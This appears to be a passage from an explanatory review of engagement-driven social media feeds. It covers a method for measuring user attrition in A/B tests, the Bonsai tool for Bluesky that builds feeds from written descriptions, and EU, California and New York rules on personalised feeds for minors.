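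An ordinary test can miss this loss if it averages only over the users who remain. Suppose 10% of users leave and the rest click 5% more. Total clicks are then 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 of what they were, a fall of 5.5%.

The method groups people by the day they entered the test. People who joined on Monday and Thursday reach their third day with the new version on different dates, but the method can combine their third-day results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It then fits one curve to activity per remaining user and another to the share of users who remain. Multiplying the two curves and adding up the results over future days gives the users' total value to the company.

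Simionato and colleagues added artificial effects to 14 days of real clicks from 41,768 users. The first week showed a gain, the long-run effect on people who stayed was close to zero, and the total effect was clearly negative. The new method's confidence intervals were half as wide as an older method's. But the artificial effects followed the same kind of curve that the new method fits, which made the task easier. A curve fitted to the first two weeks would probably have missed the sharp rise after 80 days in Kuaishou's test of RLUR.

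A company could use the method to detect that a change is driving people away, but not that people want to leave the feed and can't, because the method would count their continued use as value.

### Feeds that users describe in words

Users could also decide what a feed is for. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) built a tool for the social network Bluesky that creates a feed from a written description, such as a request for thoughtful posts about climate policy without the arguments. A language model suggests accounts and searches to use as sources, and turns the description into a list of what to include and what to limit. It then scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the description, and removes posts that score 0. The user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the ranking, and can edit any of these choices.

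Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days. They found new material and filtered out posts they didn't want, but making a feed took more effort than they were used to. When other people checked samples of posts against the written instructions, they judged 70% relevant and said that 7% should have been left out. All but one of the participants were academics, and the study didn't test whether anyone spent less time on Bluesky or found it easier to stop.

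Bonsai doesn't learn from what its user lingers on, so it can't discover that user's weak points. Engagement still affects the feed through the popularity score, which counts other people's likes, replies and reposts, though users can give it less weight. A description of topics doesn't limit the number of posts, so a feed that matches it perfectly could still go on for too long.

A bigger problem is that most people leave the settings alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few per cent of users adjust their ranking other than by choosing whom to follow. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default.

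### Non-personalised feeds and the law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer users of all ages a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling them, which in practice means a chronological or otherwise non-personalised feed. Moehring and colleagues say these feeds are often hard to find and few people use them. They worry that a dull alternative could even help companies, which can cite users switching back as proof that people prefer ranking by engagement. For minors, Moehring and colleagues propose a default feed designed for long-term value, or a non-personalised feed if a company doesn't know how to design for that value.

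American states have gone further and restricted the default feed. California's law SB 976 bars platforms from algorithmically recommending posts to minors without their parents' consent. In August 2026, a federal judge rejected requests from Google, TikTok and Meta to block the law (MediaPost, *California Can Enforce Social Media Recommendation Restrictions, Judge Says*, 2026). The judge regarded a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests rather than protected speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). The Supreme Court had left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour count as expression.

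In September, after that ruling, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in Meta's case against the law that the law violates teenagers' own right to receive recommended posts (Mackey, 2026, *California's “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). Governor Gavin Newsom has also signed a law that bars companies from offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

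New York passed a similar law in 2024 and published the detailed rules in July 2026. The rules restrict minors' access to feeds based on their previous likes or engagement, ban notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m., and require large platforms to check users' ages (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). Parents can allow the personalised feed. The rules are due to take effect on 25 January 2027, but the trade group NetChoice has asked a federal court to block them (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules before January start*, 2026).

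New York's rules haven't taken effect, so nobody knows how much they will reduce use. Experiments suggest the effect on each person could be large. Showing random posts cut time on the Indian app in Kalra's study by 35%, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Twitter users kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But those users couldn't switch back, whereas parents in New York can consent to a personalised feed. If a non-personalised feed cut a teenager's time by 35% and half of parents allowed personalisation, the average fall would be 17.5%. Some of that time would probably go to other apps.

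Removing personalisation also doesn't stop a company from optimising the feed. If the rules cover only what a feed learns from the individual child, a company could still rank posts by what holds most teenagers' attention and show everyone the same sequence. Such a feed wouldn't necessarily be gentler. In the YouTube audit, recommendations were angrier without a viewing history than with one.
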